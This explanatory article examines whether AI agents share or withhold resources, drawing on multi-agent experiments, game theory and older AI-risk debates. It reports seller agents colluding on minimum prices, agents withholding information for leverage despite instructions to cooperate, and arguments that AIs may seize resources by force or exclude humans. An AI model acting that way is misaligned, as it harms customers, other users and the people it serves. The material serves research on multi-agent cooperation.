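# Whether AI agents share resources with one another or withhold them

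## What it means for AI agents to share or withhold

AI agents are software systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal, today usually with a large language model choosing each action. As people give them more work, agents increasingly encounter agents that work for someone else, and one often has something another needs, such as computing budget, money, a tool, an access permission or information. Whether an agent shares what it has is a question about cooperation, which researchers were already studying in much simpler programs forty years ago.

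*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates four researchers who each have an agent looking after jobs that run overnight on a shared computing cluster. Together the jobs would generate 288 million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write, but the budget for the night is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs supply evidence for a launch decision on Monday, Viktor's ten are for a paper about to go to print, and Omar's 40 are routine checks. Rosa's single job is by far the largest, at 90 million tokens. She tells her agent that Friday would be fine, but nobody tells the other three agents.

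All the jobs start automatically. At their planned rates, they together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after a little over five hours, while most of the jobs need fifteen. If no agent steps in, almost nothing will be finished by the end of the night. Postponing Rosa's job and dropping Omar's checks would leave enough tokens for all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's. The other agents can see Rosa's job and its token use on a dashboard, and can even cancel it, but they don't know that she doesn't mind waiting.

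### Agents and what they can share

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, tends to use "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, but notes that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. In practice, a language-model agent is a loop. The model writes text, the software around it carries out part of that text as a command (such as reading a file, cancelling a job or messaging a colleague), and the result goes back to the model, which writes again.

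Each agent in the overnight case works from its own context, the text available to its model, which opens with one user's request. The other agents therefore won't see Rosa's remark about Friday unless her agent passes it on. An agent withholds a resource when it could pass it on to another agent that needs it but doesn't. This can happen without any plan or ill will, because an agent that does nothing withholds by default.

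The problem exists only because four agents divide the work. Paliskara and colleagues also ran the case with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all four users. It reads Rosa's remark in the same message as Nadia's deadline, and there is no other agent for it to share information with. The more interesting arrangement is the peer-to-peer team, in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another.

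When one agent spends a token, no other agent can use it. Economists call such a resource rival, because one user either uses it up or occupies it, as a patient occupies a clinic appointment. A fact is non-rival, because an agent can tell it to others and still know it. Tools and permissions can be partly rival and partly non-rival. An agent could copy an access key for a hundred others, but every call made with the key uses up some of the budget behind it.

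When a rival resource such as tokens is scarce, some agents must go without, and the question is which ones. An agent that refuses to share its tokens may be serving its user properly, and agents that share generously can still waste the budget on unimportant jobs. A non-rival resource, such as a fact, can be used by every agent at once, so withholding a useful fact hurts the group and, in the simplest case, benefits no one.

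Sharing without any loss is rarer than it sounds, because sharing even a non-rival resource can still leave an agent worse off. When Rosa's agent reveals that her job can wait, it keeps that knowledge but weakens her claim to tonight's budget, because the others now know whose job to cut first. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies sharing in a setting without this drawback. Ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them and need one another's pieces to complete tasks. Sending a piece is free, the sender keeps its copy, and an agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits.

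### What counts as a default

An agent's default is what it does when neither its instructions nor its rewards favor sharing or withholding. An agent that shares after its user tells it to cooperate is following instructions, and one that shares because it earns a bonus for each item sent is responding to an incentive. A designer cannot infer from either case what the agent would do without the instruction or bonus. Studies often call all three behaviors "cooperation".

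The experiment by Yadav and colleagues shows how easily instructed sharing can be confused with sharing by default. Every agent is told to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. One variant also tells agents to send information to whoever asks for it. Another adds a payment of $1,000 for each piece of information sent, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. Because every condition includes the instruction to cooperate, none measures what agents do by default. Withholding is more concerning here than it would be without that instruction, because the agent is also failing to do what it was asked, while sharing is weaker evidence of what the agent would do unasked.

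The same mixture can appear within a single paper. In Paliskara and colleagues' overnight case, each user describes only their own jobs and why those jobs matter, and Nadia's agent has no instruction to give way. In another of their cases, four users' code changes queue for one testing machine, and every agent is told in a file of working notes that not everything will fit and that the least critical change should be delayed.

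AI agents may have no default behavior that is entirely free of outside influence. Rosa tells her agent to bump her job if the night is tight and to leave a note, which is nearly an instruction to share. The messaging tool's description recommends using it to coordinate with others. Every model's training has also rewarded some habits over others, so an agent "left alone" still has those habits. So it is useful to ask how strongly an experiment encourages agents to share or withhold.

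### Willingness and ability

Before an agent can share, it has to notice that another agent needs something, recognise that it has that thing, and deliver it in time to be useful. To an observer, a failure at any of these steps looks the same as a refusal. Hammond and colleagues make a related distinction between cooperative capabilities and cooperative dispositions, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, because an agent that cannot find the right moment to speak needs a procedure, and rewarding it for speaking may do little.

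Yadav and colleagues test giving and asking separately by automating one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the software makes every request that an agent ought to make, so the group's results depend on whether the holders respond. In the other, the software truthfully answers every request, so the results depend on how well agents ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. If a group does well only when the answers are automatic, its problem lies in giving. However, the design doesn't distinguish an agent that decides to keep a piece from one that sends it late or makes a mistake in sending it.

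Agents can fail to notice what needs sharing even when none of them has a motive to withhold it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a "hidden profile" task in which four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favour the wrong option, and the deciding facts are split among them, each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chooses correctly nearly every time. Groups built on most of the models chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of episodes, while groups built on the strongest, Mythos 5, did so in about 85 percent.

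The agents had to recognize that a private fact was decisive, say so, and keep saying so against an apparent consensus, and the others had to believe them. Anthropic reports that all its models understand in the abstract that a consensus is not proof, but that they lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". This is neither clearly unwillingness nor clearly inability, and the same may be true of much of what looks like withholding.

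### Two games

Game theory provides the standard tools for analyzing cases where agents have something to lose by sharing. Suppose two agents each hold a block of computing time worth 1 to its holder and 3 to the other agent, whose job is more urgent at that hour. Each decides whether to hand over its block without knowing the other's choice. Now suppose each instead holds a fact with the same values, which it can share without giving anything up. The table gives the payoffs, agent A's first.

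| What the agents do | Computing time (rival) | A fact (non-rival, free to send) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass it on | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only A passes it on | 0, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Only B passes it on | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Neither passes it on | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The computing-time column is a prisoner's dilemma. If B gives up its block, A gets 4 by keeping its own and 3 by giving it up. If B keeps its block, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 0 by giving it up. Whatever B does, A does better by keeping its block. The same is true for B, so two agents that reason this way end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls these payoffs the temptation (4), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). Any numbers ranked in that order would produce the same dilemma.

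The dilemma disappears in the column for facts. A's payoff is 4 if B sends its fact and 1 if B doesn't, whatever A does, so self-interest gives A no reason to share or withhold. Yadav and colleagues set up this situation. They use the term "instruction-utility gap" for the gap between an instruction to help the group and a payoff that doesn't depend on helping. Because an agent's choice doesn't affect its own payoff here, that choice comes from its instructions and habits.

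The public goods game extends the computing-time problem to larger groups. Each of n players starts with some units and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor r and split equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. A player who starts with e units and gives c ends up with

e − c + (r/n) × (everything in the pot).

An agent that gives one unit gets back r/n units, so it loses by giving whenever r is smaller than n. The group gets r units for each unit given, so it gains whenever r is larger than 1. When r is between 1 and n, giving helps the group but leaves the giver worse off.

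With four agents holding 10 units each and r = 2, an agent gets back half a unit for each unit it gives. If all four give everything, the pot of 40 doubles to 80 and each receives 20. If none gives, each keeps its 10. If three give everything and one gives nothing, each receives 15 from the pot, and the one that gave nothing ends with 25. That agent is free-riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. Both games are social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating although all would be better off if all cooperated.

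These results describe what a purely self-interested player would do in a single round, not how players actually behave. People in laboratory versions of the public goods game usually contribute something, and usually less as the rounds go by. Language-model agents may also depart from the theory because their payoffs are often just numbers in a prompt, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model acts on them. Repetition and reputation also change a player's incentives.

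The overnight budget resembles a public goods game in reverse, where the tokens start in the common pot and an agent contributes by leaving them there. But Rosa loses almost nothing by waiting until Friday, so the dilemma in her case is mild.

### From benevolent agents to agents with their own goals

Early research on groups of programs mostly had no place for these games because it assumed that agents would cooperate. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) complained that virtually everyone in the field, then called distributed artificial intelligence, gave their agents identical or at least non-conflicting goals. Such agents trade data and carry out one another's requests as a matter of course. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it, so their agents would not necessarily help one another "with information or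 with actions". One of their examples resembles products described today: an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with someone else's automated secretary while looking after its own owner's wishes.

Binding deals can take the place of benevolence. Each agent lists the joint outcomes it would accept, and if any outcome appears on every list, a fair arbiter picks one and all the agents must carry out their part. In the computing-time example, both agents could list "both pass it on" and be held to it, which removes the danger of giving and getting nothing back. The deals have to be binding because an agent that can only send messages can promise a block of computing time and then keep it for itself.

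Other work explains help between agents without benevolence by what they need from one another. Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, starts from a "Principle of Non-Benevolence", under which each agent decides for itself whether to cooperate, and then maps who depends on whom. Two agents that need each other have grounds to cooperate if they need each other for the same goal, and to trade if the goals are different. In Sichman's imaginary laboratory, a telecommunications expert has to review a paper on signal processing and a signal-processing expert has to review one on telecommunications, so they swap. A third researcher needs someone to typeset an article, which either expert could do, but neither expert needs anything from that researcher.

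Defaults matter most in that last relation, since the helper gets nothing in return from the exchange. Agents can also fail to share without being selfish. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency* (Sichman and Demazeau, 1995), shows that an agent with an incomplete picture of another's abilities may not realise that it depends on the other. It then never asks for help, the other has no reason to offer it, and possibly neither ever finds out about the dependence.

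Sichman and Demazeau assumed that agents differ in what they can do. Agents running on the same language model differ mainly in their instructions, tools, permissions and the facts in their context, but they can still depend on one another. Even if Nadia's agent and Rosa's ran on the same model, Nadia's would need the one sentence that only Rosa's has read.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

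Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such groups by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In the hidden-profile groups, for example, all four agents want the right candidate, but the decisive fact goes unused. Conflict occurs when agents whose goals differ but overlap fail to cooperate. The term covers any outcome where one party could be made better off without making another worse off, including the depletion of a common resource, even if no agent is hostile.

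Agents collude when they cooperate in ways people did not want. When Anthropic gave agents competing as sellers a private channel, the agents used it to agree on minimum prices by the third round. They shared information quickly and effectively, but customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

The labels depend on goals as much as on behaviour. If the overnight budget runs out because Rosa's agent never mentioned Friday, the result counts as conflict, because four people with different aims all did worse than they needed to. If one researcher had owned all the jobs and given four agents a single aim, the same silence would have been miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect the difference to matter more over time. They argue that better communication and reasoning should reduce miscoordination, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those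 cases the agents' own objectives work against the outcome people want.

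## When a self-interested agent gains by sharing

An agent that cares only about its own payoff won't share its computing time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and it is indifferent to sharing a fact when doing so doesn't affect its payoff. But agents that work alongside each other usually interact more than once. They may also compete for the same customer, take things from one another, or have something to sell. Simple algebra shows when each of these conditions makes sharing worthwhile.

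### Repeated favours

Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and in each round each can do the other a favour. The giver of a favour loses c and the receiver gains b. In the computing-time example, c = 1 and b = 3. Each agent values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now. The simplest interpretation of d is the probability that the two will meet again. Each agent helps until the other refuses once, and then never helps again.

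If both keep helping, each gains b − c in every round, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − d). An agent that refuses gets one favour without paying for it, worth b, and then nothing. Helping is at least as good as refusing when

(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b, which rearranges to d ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for d is 1/3. At d = 0.5, helping is worth 4 and refusing is worth 3, so a selfish agent helps. At d = 0.2, helping is worth only 2.5, so it refuses. A selfish agent will therefore help a colleague it will probably work with again tomorrow, since d is well above 1/3, but not a stranger it will never meet again, since d is 0.

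Mutual help is stable above the threshold, but it may never start, because mutual refusal is also stable. Neither agent gains by being the only one to help. Retaliation depends on noticing refusals, so if an agent notices a refusal only with probability m, the threshold rises to c/(c + m(b − c)). In the example, this is 1/2 when half of all refusals go unnoticed. A late message looks the same as a refusal, so under permanent retaliation a single delay ends the cooperation.

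The two agents' needs also have to be roughly balanced. An agent that gives a favour every round but needs one only every fourth round gives up 1 and gets back 0.75 per round on average, so helping leaves it worse off, however much it values the future. The extreme case is the researcher in Sichman's imaginary laboratory who needs typesetting but has nothing the others want.

Cooperation can also break down when agents know which round is last. Self-interested agents won't help in the last round, because there is no future cooperation to protect. They then have nothing to lose by withholding help in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro says in the slides for Self-Aware Systems' *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009) that agents with limited reasoning power can cooperate even in a game of fixed length, and he suggests using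 up their processing in signalling. If so, better reasoning could make agents less cooperative on jobs with a fixed end, because they would be more likely to work backwards from it.

### Free information

When sending a fact costs nothing, very small considerations decide what a selfish agent does. Suppose an agent counts the gains of others against itself with a weight w, and receives a reward r for each fact it sends. Sending a fact worth v to the receiver changes the sender's payoff by

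r − wv.

If r and w are both zero, the agent is indifferent. With w = 0.01 and v = 3, it loses 0.03 by sending and so withholds every time. A reward of 0.05 would make it send every time instead. The bonus in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, $1,000 per piece of information, is large enough that even if a single piece let the receiver complete a whole $10,000 task, a selfish agent would send it unless w was above 0.1.

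An agent can care about beating others without spite, for example when it is ranked on a leaderboard or competing for a customer who buys from only one seller. In a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson listed factors that keep one competitor from pulling far ahead of the rest. He argued that firms that own large shares in each other, or have the same values, mind less when another firm wins, and so share more information. In the formula, a 10 percent stake in the receiver makes w equal to −0.1, so sending a fact worth 3 to the receiver earns the sender 0.3. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky added that competitors share more readily when their rewards rise smoothly than when everything goes to whoever is first.

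Other small incentives work the same way. If an agent is otherwise exactly indifferent to sharing, the few tokens needed to write a message are enough to stop it, and a slight hope of getting something back is enough to make it share. So when a real agent consistently shares or withholds information it seems to lose nothing by sharing, the reason may be a small incentive that the designer overlooked, and not only the agent's instructions and habits.

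### Sharing under pressure

An agent may also give something up because it fears losing more. Suppose it holds a resource worth V, and another agent will challenge it for the resource with probability q. If the challenge comes, the holder loses the resource with probability p and pays k for the fight whatever the outcome. Its expected loss from standing firm is

q(pV + k),

and this is the most it will concede to prevent the challenge. With V = 100, q = 0.5, p = 0.4 and k = 10, the limit is 0.5 × (40 + 10) = 25. Sharing of this sort is grudging, in the sense that the agent gives only as much as it must to avoid a worse outcome.

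If the challenger also loses 10 in any fight, win or lose, it expects to gain 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 by fighting, so it won't accept less than 30 to stay away. The holder thinks a fight is only half likely, so it offers at most 25. If it were certain of a fight unless it shared, it would give up to 50, and any transfer between 30 and 50 would suit both. That range is 20 wide because the two would waste 20 in total by fighting. A challenger that intends to fight therefore gains by convincing the holder that it will.

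Holders can make commitments too. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference presentation, credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an AI might rewrite its own goals to value revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and then show the new goals to its rivals. A rival that believes the AI has these goals has less reason to attack, which lowers q and so reduces the amount the holder will concede.

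In the overnight cluster, the other agents can cancel Rosa's job. If her agent cared only about its own tokens, it might offer them some for that reason alone, but it would offer nothing to an agent that couldn't cancel the job. In the formula, how much a grudging agent shares depends on what others can take by force, not on how badly they need it. The calculation also assumes that a concession settles the matter. If conceding only reduced the chance of a challenge from 0.5 to 0.2, the most the holder would concede would fall from 25 to about 16, and it would fall further if the first concession encouraged more demands.

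### Leverage and the price of a fact

In peaceful bargaining, each side's leverage comes from what it can do without the other. If an agent holds a block of computing time worth 1 to itself and 3 to another agent, it can sell the block to that agent at any price between 1 and 3. If a second buyer offers 2.5, the price must be between 2.5 and 3. If instead the first buyer can get a similar block elsewhere for 1.5, the seller can't charge more than that. Withholding is part of such bargaining, because a seller that always hands over the block on request has no way to get a good price. But a seller that withholds risks losing the sale. If it holds out for 2.8 and the buyer refuses to pay more than 2.5, the seller is left with a block worth 1 to it, and the two agents miss out on a combined gain of 2.

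An agent that holds a useful fact loses its leverage once it reveals the fact. A buyer can't judge what the fact is worth until it knows it, and by then it has no need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. Suppose half the facts for sale are worth 3 to the buyer and the other half are worthless. A buyer that can't tell them apart pays at most 1.5. If revealing a good fact leaves its holder worse off by 2, perhaps because it weakens the holder's position elsewhere, the holder won't sell at 1.5. Only worthless facts are then for sale, so a sensible buyer pays nothing, and the two agents miss a trade that would have left them better off by 1 in total. Resale makes the problem worse because the first buyer can copy the fact and undercut the seller.

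One solution is to sell the use of a fact and keep the fact itself. An agent that knows how to repair a broken program can charge for the repair. Hanson suggests that AIs could also reveal parts of their internal workings to show that they believe what they state, which people can't do. Contracts and reputation also help.

Two agents could also merge instead of trading. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai compares two AIs with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows more than the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when someone acting for another doesn't quite serve their interests. Dai thinks merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, since two AIs could create something like a third AI to act for both.

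### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The examples so far have assumed the agents' payoffs. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to acquire resources, because more matter, energy, space and time would help with almost any goal. In Omohundro's example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both.

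Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that an agent gains by taking resources early, since it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. When someone else already has the resources, the agent has reason to get them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Because trade is one of these methods, wanting resources doesn't determine how an agent will treat others, which depends on which method has the smallest downside for the agent. The argument also applies more directly to rival resources than to facts, since an agent needs some further reason, such as competition or leverage, to keep a fact to itself.

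In the talk, Omohundro counts an agent as exploited if it loses resources without getting something it values enough to make up for the loss. Other agents have an incentive to find weaknesses they can exploit, and an agent able to improve itself has an incentive to remove them. A habit of giving tokens to whoever asks would be a weakness in the chess robot, but not in an agent that values other agents' success, because such an agent gets something it wants by giving. Omohundro therefore recommends building AI systems with cooperative goals, together with laws and ways to enforce them.

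Philosophers have questioned how much such an argument can predict. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the related claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give, so the claim may not help much in predicting which option the agent will choose. Sharing often presents this difficulty. When an agent gives up computing time for an ally's goodwill, for example, it can be hard to tell whether it has gained or lost power overall.

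### What the resource theorems assume

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument in mathematical form. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and this allocation determines which actions it can take in them. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total. More resources can never hurt the agent, because they only add to its options.

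The main result is about an agent that doesn't care what happens in a particular region. Suppose it can extract resources there by a plan that eventually returns the resources it uses, as solar panels return the energy that went into making them. If the extracted resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan involves extracting them. Another theorem covers an agent that cares about the region a little. If its best total elsewhere is 100 without the extra resources and 130 with them, it will extract them as long as the best and worst outcomes in the region differ by less than 30 in value to the agent.

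A toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how thoroughly such an agent would use available resources. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. If it doesn't care about a region, and the other regions contain enough zeros, every best plan destroys all the bits there or all but one. If it does care about the region, it sets bits to 1 and destroys the rest. Either way, it changes the region, which harms any inhabitants who want something other than 1s.

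Waser and Hall argued that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. In response, Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this up to a point, but say an agent will cooperate only while that brings it more than it could get by force or other means. Its choice therefore depends heavily on its strength. In the example from the section on pressure, an agent with a 40 percent chance of seizing a resource worth 100, at a cost of 10, expects to gain 30 from the attempt, so it does better to accept a trade worth 35. An agent with a 95 percent chance and a cost of 1 expects to gain 94, so it would reject the same trade. Richer resources elsewhere don't protect nearby ones, because an agent that profits from taking both will take both.

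This conclusion depends on a model with only one real decision-maker. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can handle other agents only if the first agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions, whoever else is present. Opponents plan responses, form alliances or threaten retaliation only if the modeller has written that into how a region behaves. The agent also always finds its best plan, which no real system can do, and it isn't part of the world it acts on. The theorems are sound for an agent far stronger than everything around it. For several agents of similar strength, they don't settle the terms of trade or the risks that determine whether trade is better than force.

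### Gains from trade and the cost of fighting

An agent can gain from trading even with a partner that is worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour agent A can write six analyses or three test suites, while agent B can write one analysis or one test suite. To write a suite, A gives up two analyses, but B gives up only one. If B writes a suite for A in exchange for one and a half analyses, each ends up half an analysis better off. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it gives A a reason to keep B running and supply it with what it needs. Agents running on the same language model would need different tools, permissions or information to gain in this way.

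Supervising B can cancel this gain. Yudkowsky notes that an unreliable worker has to be trained, watched and checked. If A needs ten minutes to check each of B's suites, it completes one fewer analysis, which cancels the whole gain from the trade. The faster and more capable A becomes relative to B, the more work it could have done in each minute it spends explaining and checking. Yudkowsky expected this eventually to exclude humans from such trades, because an AI that thinks thousands of times faster would have little reason to spend a subjective year explaining an idea to someone who could barely follow it.

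Fighting also wastes resources on both sides. Omohundro's *Co-opetition in Biology, Economics, and AI* (2009) describes economic life as cooperation in creating value and competition in dividing it. In one of its examples, a predator and a gazelle compete over the gazelle's meat, but both gain by avoiding useless chases. The abstract of Self-Aware Systems' *Talk on Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009) applies the idea to conflict between advanced AIs. Each would make itself so complicated that rivals had to waste resources to sense and model it. Because this "Mutually Assured Distraction" would drain them all, they would all have an incentive to set up a peaceful arrangement instead.

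That incentive is strongest between equals. When one side can win quickly and lose almost nothing, a settlement avoids almost no waste. The slides for the same talk leave open whether two entities of different power can coexist, and whether cooperation has to be built in. A lasting relationship can still protect the weaker side. If a partner produces goods worth 10 to the stronger agent in every round, and d = 0.9, the partner's future output is worth 100, more than the 94 that the stronger agent expected from seizure. But this holds only if seizure would end the production, because an agent that can take the factory and run it equally well doesn't need the partner.

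### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sharing what AIs learn

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Sharing was central to the dispute because no single AI gets far ahead if others can soon buy, copy or imitate each improvement. Hanson asked why an AI's innovations would not spread to other AIs, and why even an unfriendly AI wouldn't use those innovations to trade instead of going to war.

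Yudkowsky replied that what AIs learn is hard to pass on. Even two copies of the same program that each see an apple for the first time will form their own concepts of it and build further ideas on those, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". Programs of different designs would have even less in common. AI developers at the time could get raw data but hardly ever bought what another system had learned, and cheaper computing made it easier to relearn everything from the data. Yudkowsky allowed that AIs of one design might trade if someone built them for it, and that sophisticated minds could sell each other major insights. But an AI able to understand and apply such an insight could do AI research itself, and by then rapid self-improvement might already have begun.

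In the post "Shared AI Wins", Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of designs and then settle on a few standards. Commercial developers had plenty of reason to make their systems compatible, even though academic researchers had little. An AI would need a great deal of accumulated content as well as a good design, and people who start from scratch rarely beat a group that pools its improvements. Hanson had made a related argument two years earlier in *Two draft papers*, a message to a mailing list. People share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with each other, yet most innovation comes from ideas shared between people, because any one person contributes so little. An AI that kept to itself would therefore need an enormous advantage in internal sharing.

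Much of this disagreement is about whether AIs are able to share. Yudkowsky's barrier would stop even a generous AI from sharing, and Hanson's standards would only make sharing easier. A selfish AI would still need a motive, which Hanson thought the market would provide. It would do so if an improvement were worth more sold than kept. But Hanson had himself imagined a company that would sell a few minor patents and keep its main improvements secret until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Secrecy is profitable for such a company only if its lead keeps growing and rivals can't copy its improvements. Hanson thought both conditions unlikely, but Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could meet them.

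Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about language-model agents. These agents exchange facts, plans and code in ordinary text, so an agent from one company can read a note left by an agent from another, much as Hanson's argument about standards would suggest. But as Yudkowsky argued, it is still hard to move what a network has learned and stored in its parameters into a network of a different design. Nearly all of what agents withhold from one another in practice, such as Rosa's remark about Friday, is information they could easily share as text.

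Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether selfish agents could sustain an economy. Hanson argued that people cooperate on a large scale because they dislike risk, their values clash mainly over resources that fighting would destroy, and they have institutions such as property rights. He thought selfish creatures would need somewhat more policing, but not vastly more. Yudkowsky thought that a modern economy relies on people's sense of honour, since nobody can watch everyone who might cheat them. But his claim was about minds with limited attention, and an AI that could monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code would have much less trouble guarding against cheats.

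Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected selfish AIs to be able to cooperate with each other, but they disagreed about whether that cooperation would include humans. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would easily agree to exclude humans, who would be slow and unproductive. Hanson replied that AIs would depend on property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those rights by expropriating or killing humans. His reply assumes that AIs can't strip humans of their rights without making their own less secure. For Yudkowsky's fear to come true, AIs would have to be able to tell the two groups apart and keep their promises to each other while breaking those they made to humans.

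## What agents do when sharing information costs them nothing

When a selfish agent loses nothing by sharing a fact, a small reward can lead it to share and a slight rivalry can lead it to withhold. Even an instruction to help the group doesn't ensure success. When Yadav and colleagues gave eight language models that instruction, some groups came close to the best possible result, but others left most of the work undone. Agents with no motive to withhold information can also fail to share it, because they don't notice that it matters or they describe it in a way that their partner misreads.

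### Ten agents and a hundred pieces of information

Each run of the experiment simulates a company whose ten agents all run on the same model. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data" and "Department 3 budget", and each agent starts with a different set. An agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. Submitting a finished task earns $10,000 and brings a new task. A run lasts 20 rounds, and in each round every agent takes one turn, in random order, and can make as many requests, replies and submissions as it likes. A public directory lists who holds which piece, so agents don't have to search.

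The best policy is for an agent to ask every holder for every piece it lacks, send whatever others ask for, and submit a task as soon as it has all four pieces. Pieces that an agent requests in one round arrive in time for its turn in the next, so a task takes two rounds. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a run. Simple agents that Yadav and colleagues programmed to follow this policy finished 204 tasks on average. They exceeded 200 by reusing copies they had collected for earlier tasks.

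The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that ceiling, averaged over five runs. The last two columns show the results when software took over the requests or the replies.

| Model | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
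| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly on its own but reached 86 percent when software made the requests, so its agents were willing to send information but bad at asking for it. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the reverse pattern. They came within a tenth of the ceiling when software sent the replies, which shows that they knew how to ask for pieces and submit tasks, but stayed below a fifth of it when software made the requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models mainly fail to cooperate, whereas GPT-4.1-mini has trouble both requesting and sending information.

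### Unwilling or overloaded

A simple unwillingness to share doesn't explain o3-mini's results well, because its agents shared freely when they made their own requests. They sent truthful replies equal to 95 percent of the requests they received, and the group finished 103 tasks. When software made the requests instead, replies fell to 77 percent of requests and the group finished about 35 tasks.

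Overload may explain part of the drop. At the start of a run, ten agents with two four-piece tasks each lack about 72 pieces in total, so the software sends each agent about seven requests in the first round. The number can grow as copies spread, because the software sends a request to every agent that holds a missing piece and repeats it each round until the piece arrives. Under this load, o3-mini's agents also submitted only 61 percent of their own tasks for which they already held all four pieces, down from 95 percent. An agent that fails to submit its own finished task withholds nothing from the others and loses $10,000.

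GPT-5-mini shows the same signs of overload. With automatic requests, its agents replied to 65 percent of requests, up from 45 percent, but the group finished half as many tasks. They submitted 71 percent of the tasks that were ready, down from 95 percent. Overload can't fully explain the results, though, because both Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 finished far more tasks with automatic requests than without them. Capping the number of automatic requests in a further experiment would help to distinguish a model that won't reply from one that loses track.

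The case that agents were unwilling to share is stronger for o3, which did about equally badly whether or not software made the requests. Even so, its agents submitted only 45 percent of their ready tasks when they did everything themselves, and all of them when software handled the replies. Neither selfishness nor rivalry explains why an agent would fail to submit its own finished work.

When the group doubled from ten agents to 20, total output fell as a share of the approximate ceiling for each group size, from 79 to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50 to 47 percent for o3-mini, and from 65 to 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Yadav and colleagues report a sharp drop in the share of ready tasks submitted for nearly every model, including from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent for o3-mini. However, their figures for 20 agents are total output divided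 by 400, the approximate ceiling for that group size, so they measure something different from their figures for ten.

The response rate is an unreliable measure of withholding. It compares truthful sends with requests, so sending information that nobody requested raises it. Asking three holders for the same piece lowers it if only one replies, even though the agent needs only one copy. In one condition, DeepSeek-R1 reached 82 percent of the ceiling with a response rate of 57 percent. The paper also gives two different rates for what appear to be the same 20-round runs: 94.6 and 70.5 percent for o3-mini, and 77.0 and 15.8 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Total output is the safer measure, but it is better evidence that information didn't reach the agents who needed it than of why it didn't.

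### Bargaining over something free

Yadav and colleagues looked for evidence of the agents' reasons in a "private thoughts" field, which each agent had to fill in every turn and other agents couldn't see. They searched 8,807 of these entries for language about withholding, leverage and putting one's own tasks first. They found it in 39 percent of o3's entries and 8 percent of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

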